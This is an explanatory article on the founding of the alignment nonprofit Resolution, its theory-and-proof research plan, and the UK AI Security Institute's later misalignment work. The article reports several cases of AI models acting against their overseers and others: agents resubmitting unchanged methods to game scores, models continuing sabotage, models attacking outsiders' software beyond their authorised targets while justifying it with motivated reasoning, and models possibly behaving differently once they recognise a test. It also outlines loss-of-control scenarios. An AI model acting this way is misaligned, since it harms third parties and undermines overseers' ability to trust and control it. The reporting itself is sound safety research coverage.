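Much of Resolution's research plan comes from the institute. Resolution still seeks asymptotic guarantees, and still expects to prove them only under assumptions about training, since nobody can yet prove them for neural networks. It is continuing to work on debate and other forms of scalable oversight, but Irving now describes these as part of a portfolio that also includes learning theory, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy and the study of personas.

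A persona in this sense is a set of traits that tend to occur together in a model's behaviour. Irving gave the example of an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user also began to praise dictators. If such links persist in more capable models, developers might be able to influence a great deal of behaviour by training a few traits. But heavy training can break the links, and a superintelligent system's traits would have to differ somewhat from those a model learns from human writing.

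Resolution's founders don't think any single approach is very likely to work. Suppose each of the six areas has an independent 15% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 62%

The areas aren't really independent, since superintelligence could arrive before the work in any of them is ready. If there were an even chance of that, the figure would fall to 31%. Gillen wrote that most safety research, including his own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that work to delay it should generally take priority.

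The founders also expect the areas to fill gaps in one another. The institute's theorists had proved results about the equilibrium of a debate but couldn't show that training would reach it. Learning theory might explain which equilibria real training reaches. Timaeus's methods might also show when in training an intervention would have most effect, and debate could help decide which behaviour to reward at that point.

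One of Resolution's arguments for putting everyone in a single organisation is that such exchanges happen slowly between separate ones. If separate groups compared notes every six months and superintelligence were three years away, they would do so only six times. The research directors will choose their own topics and staff, and report to Irving.

### Whether proofs make automated research easier to check

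The largest change from the institute's strategy is that Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems that help the researchers it employs. Irving described the alignment team's approach at the institute as a bet on building up the field.

Its founders argue that theory suits this kind of automation because AI systems can produce far more ideas than people can assess, and theory provides another way to reject the bad ones. Suppose agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which only 10 are sound. An experiment passes 90% of the sound ideas and 10% of the others, which leaves 108 ideas, 9 of them sound. If those ideas then go through a theoretical check that is equally accurate, and whose mistakes are independent of the experiment's, about 18 remain, and about 8 of those are sound. The second check raises the share of sound ideas from about 8% to 45%.

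Proofs also give an AI system a definite goal, because a program such as Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. In Anthropic's study of automated researchers, some agents resubmitted unchanged methods to try to get a better score. Lean would reject an invalid proof however many times an agent submitted it.

AI systems made rapid progress in mathematics during 2026. In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In May, another unreleased model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. Resolution's founders cited this result as a sign that automated research might now be feasible.

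OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed around the start of August. An early version of GPT-6 Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote a version of each proof in Lean. Lean can check all ten proofs, so verifying them doesn't require a patient expert or trust in OpenAI.

Several of the results are in areas that the alignment team had recruited from. One is a lower bound on the work needed to compute a quantity called the permanent with arithmetic formulas. Another shows that two players who share a quantum system and play many copies of a game at once have a chance of winning every copy that shrinks exponentially as the number of copies grows. A third is about a lattice problem that matters for cryptography. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Google had also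 reported advances in mathematics.

OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) took this as the cost per problem and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving. If only one attempt in 50 succeeded, each result would have cost $100,000, which is still less than a quarter of an average Alignment Project grant.

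These results are good evidence for part of Resolution's argument. An AI system can now prove difficult theorems in complexity theory, and a computer can check the proofs. But mathematicians had stated all ten problems long before the model attempted them, and in alignment, deciding what to prove is often the hard part.

Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to prove that a training method would make the chemical plant assistant honest. The system might define an honest assistant as one that never states a falsehood, and then prove the theorem for an assistant that never answers. Lean would accept the proof because it checks only that the conclusion follows from the definitions. People still have to judge whether the definitions capture what they meant. The error in the first prover-estimator theorem was also in a definition.

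Resolution's founders acknowledge this difficulty, writing that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that AI systems don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. They also accept that their proofs will concern simplified models, so even a formally checked proof would benefit from an experiment. They are not confident that automation will work in time, and Gillen doesn't know how much AI will speed up his team's work.

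The founders went further, writing that a proof is "worth a thousand experiments" and that even a "pseudo-proof" is worth hundreds. They offered no evidence for these numbers, and the second looks particularly doubtful because an informal argument written by an AI system is the kind of output that OpenAI found hard to assess in February. If Resolution's systems produced thousands of such arguments, experts would again have more than they could check.

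### What the institute does now

The institute's leadership also changed in the summer. UKTN (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur who had advised the government and helped to set up the institute, had become its director. He replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. De Zoete and Burnikell both came from technology policy, so neither directly replaced Irving as a scientist. In October the institute was inviting expressions of interest from potential research directors.

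That invitation was one of eight entries in UK AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute*. The only job listed under alignment was to lead work on "agentic AI risk modelling and mitigations". The institute also wanted a researcher or engineer for its Alignment Red Team, which tests models for misaligned behaviour. Robert Kirk was the team's acting lead, according to MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*. None of the eight job titles mentioned debate, complexity theory or learning theory. However, the list covers only vacancies, so some theorists may have stayed.

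UK AISI's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* describes the new work. Researchers will study specific ways people could lose control of an AI system, such as an agent carrying out a long cyber attack, or a model hiding its real aims while its developer uses it internally. For each scenario, they will set out the chain of causes, the underlying assumptions and how plausible the scenario is with present and expected systems. They will then specify the tests the institute's other teams should run.

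The new work partly resembles a safety case sketch, but it turns gaps in the evidence into tests of models instead of the mathematical problems that came out of the sketch for debate. It starts from the ways a system could fail and doesn't require a training method that would make the system safe.

The institute was testing models for misalignment well before the founders left and continued after some of the theorists had gone, so this work didn't replace the theory programme. In one set of tests, researchers placed a model partway through an act of sabotage to see whether it would carry on. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 did 3% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

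The most substantial alignment study since then, dated 23 October 2026 on the institute's website, investigates the July security incident. Järviniemi and colleagues first recreated the incident, in which Mythos 5 had attacked a software project outside its test. They then built 100 simulated cyber challenges to test whether other models would do something similar. Each model had an authorised target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it, and could try to get round the problem by attacking an outsider's software. The models had no real internet access.

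Six of the eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in at least one run. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the other six in 8% or fewer. The behaviour in the incident was therefore not limited to one model or one company.

Mythos 5 also tended to justify its attacks with bad arguments. When the researchers asked whether the person it had attacked was real, it often argued that the person was simulated, for reasons that didn't support that conclusion. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that would have let the model continue. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues called it a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion helped them finish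 a task.

Anthropic's newer models behaved much better in the simulations. But they were also more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had improved or had only recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra presented the opposite problem. In 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have behaved differently if it had believed they were real.

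Difficulties like these were among the alignment team's reasons for starting with theory. Learning theorists could also follow up Järviniemi and colleagues' suspicion about training by studying when a reward for finished tasks favours a system that deceives itself about the evidence. The institute found the problem just as some of the people best placed to do that work were leaving.

### Government as a home for theory

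Resolution's founders explained why they hadn't joined an AI company but didn't complain about government. They feared that company safety teams had settled on too few approaches, most of them experimental. They also thought they might "need to yell" if they found only obstacles to alignment, which is easier to do from outside a company. Clark, who co-founded an AI company, welcomed their independence for the same reason.

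The founders' case for a large nonprofit suggests some limits to what the institute could offer. They wanted a large group of theorists in one place, a big budget for computing, and enough security to be trusted with the newest models. The institute had to spread its money and staff over every serious risk from AI.

| | The institute | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year for all its work | $108 million, and up to $52 million more |
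| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in all its teams | 40 to 80 people planned within two years |
| Pay | £125,000 to £135,000 for a workstream lead | "Well above nonprofit and academic norms", but without the equity that AI companies offer |
| Place | London, with at least 40% of working time in the office | Berkeley, with some staff working remotely |

The institute's pay and office terms come from UK AISI's *Workstream Lead*, an advertisement for people to run research teams. Applicants had to obtain security clearance, and the department could not sponsor visas. Eligibility was mostly limited to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, and certain Europeans. The rules vary by post, since a year earlier the institute could consider applicants of any nationality for its research manager. But a restriction like this would rule out many of the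 world's few experienced alignment theorists.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that the institute found it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior researchers. This matters more for theory than for testing, because a theory team needs someone with the experience to recognise which problems are worth years of effort, whereas several engineers can share the work of building an evaluation.

The nonprofit, Resolution, has only one funder so far, Coefficient Giving, and nearly a third of the grant is conditional. Resolution hopes to raise more from the OpenAI Foundation and from a wave of donations it expects after Anthropic's stock market flotation. It could therefore come to depend on wealth made from AI companies, even though it wants to be free to criticise them. It will also have to persuade those companies to share their newest models, much as the institute does.

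Government has advantages for some kinds of alignment work. Irving valued the institute's closeness to national security officials and policymakers. He also found that some governments listen only to other governments. When the institute presented its own research with studies by groups such as METR, foreign officials paid more attention than they would have to those groups alone.

In his farewell post, Irving wrote that the institute's work is sometimes good because it happens inside the government, and sometimes because the institute is an independent research organisation full of talented people. Work on debate theorems belongs mostly in the second category, because a proof is just as convincing when written outside government, and a nonprofit can hire the same mathematician with fewer restrictions. The incident investigation belongs more in the first, since the institute had a public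 duty to explain what had happened in its own tests and a direct route to ministers.

The move also shows how much a small programme depends on a few people. The theorems, the problem lists and the safety case sketch are public, so anyone can build on them, and new theorems about debate have appeared since the launch. The institute's own expertise is harder to replace. Its 60 grants were still under way when the founders left, and somebody has to advise the grantees and judge whether their results matter. Irving can help as an adviser, but he now runs his own organisation eight time zones away.
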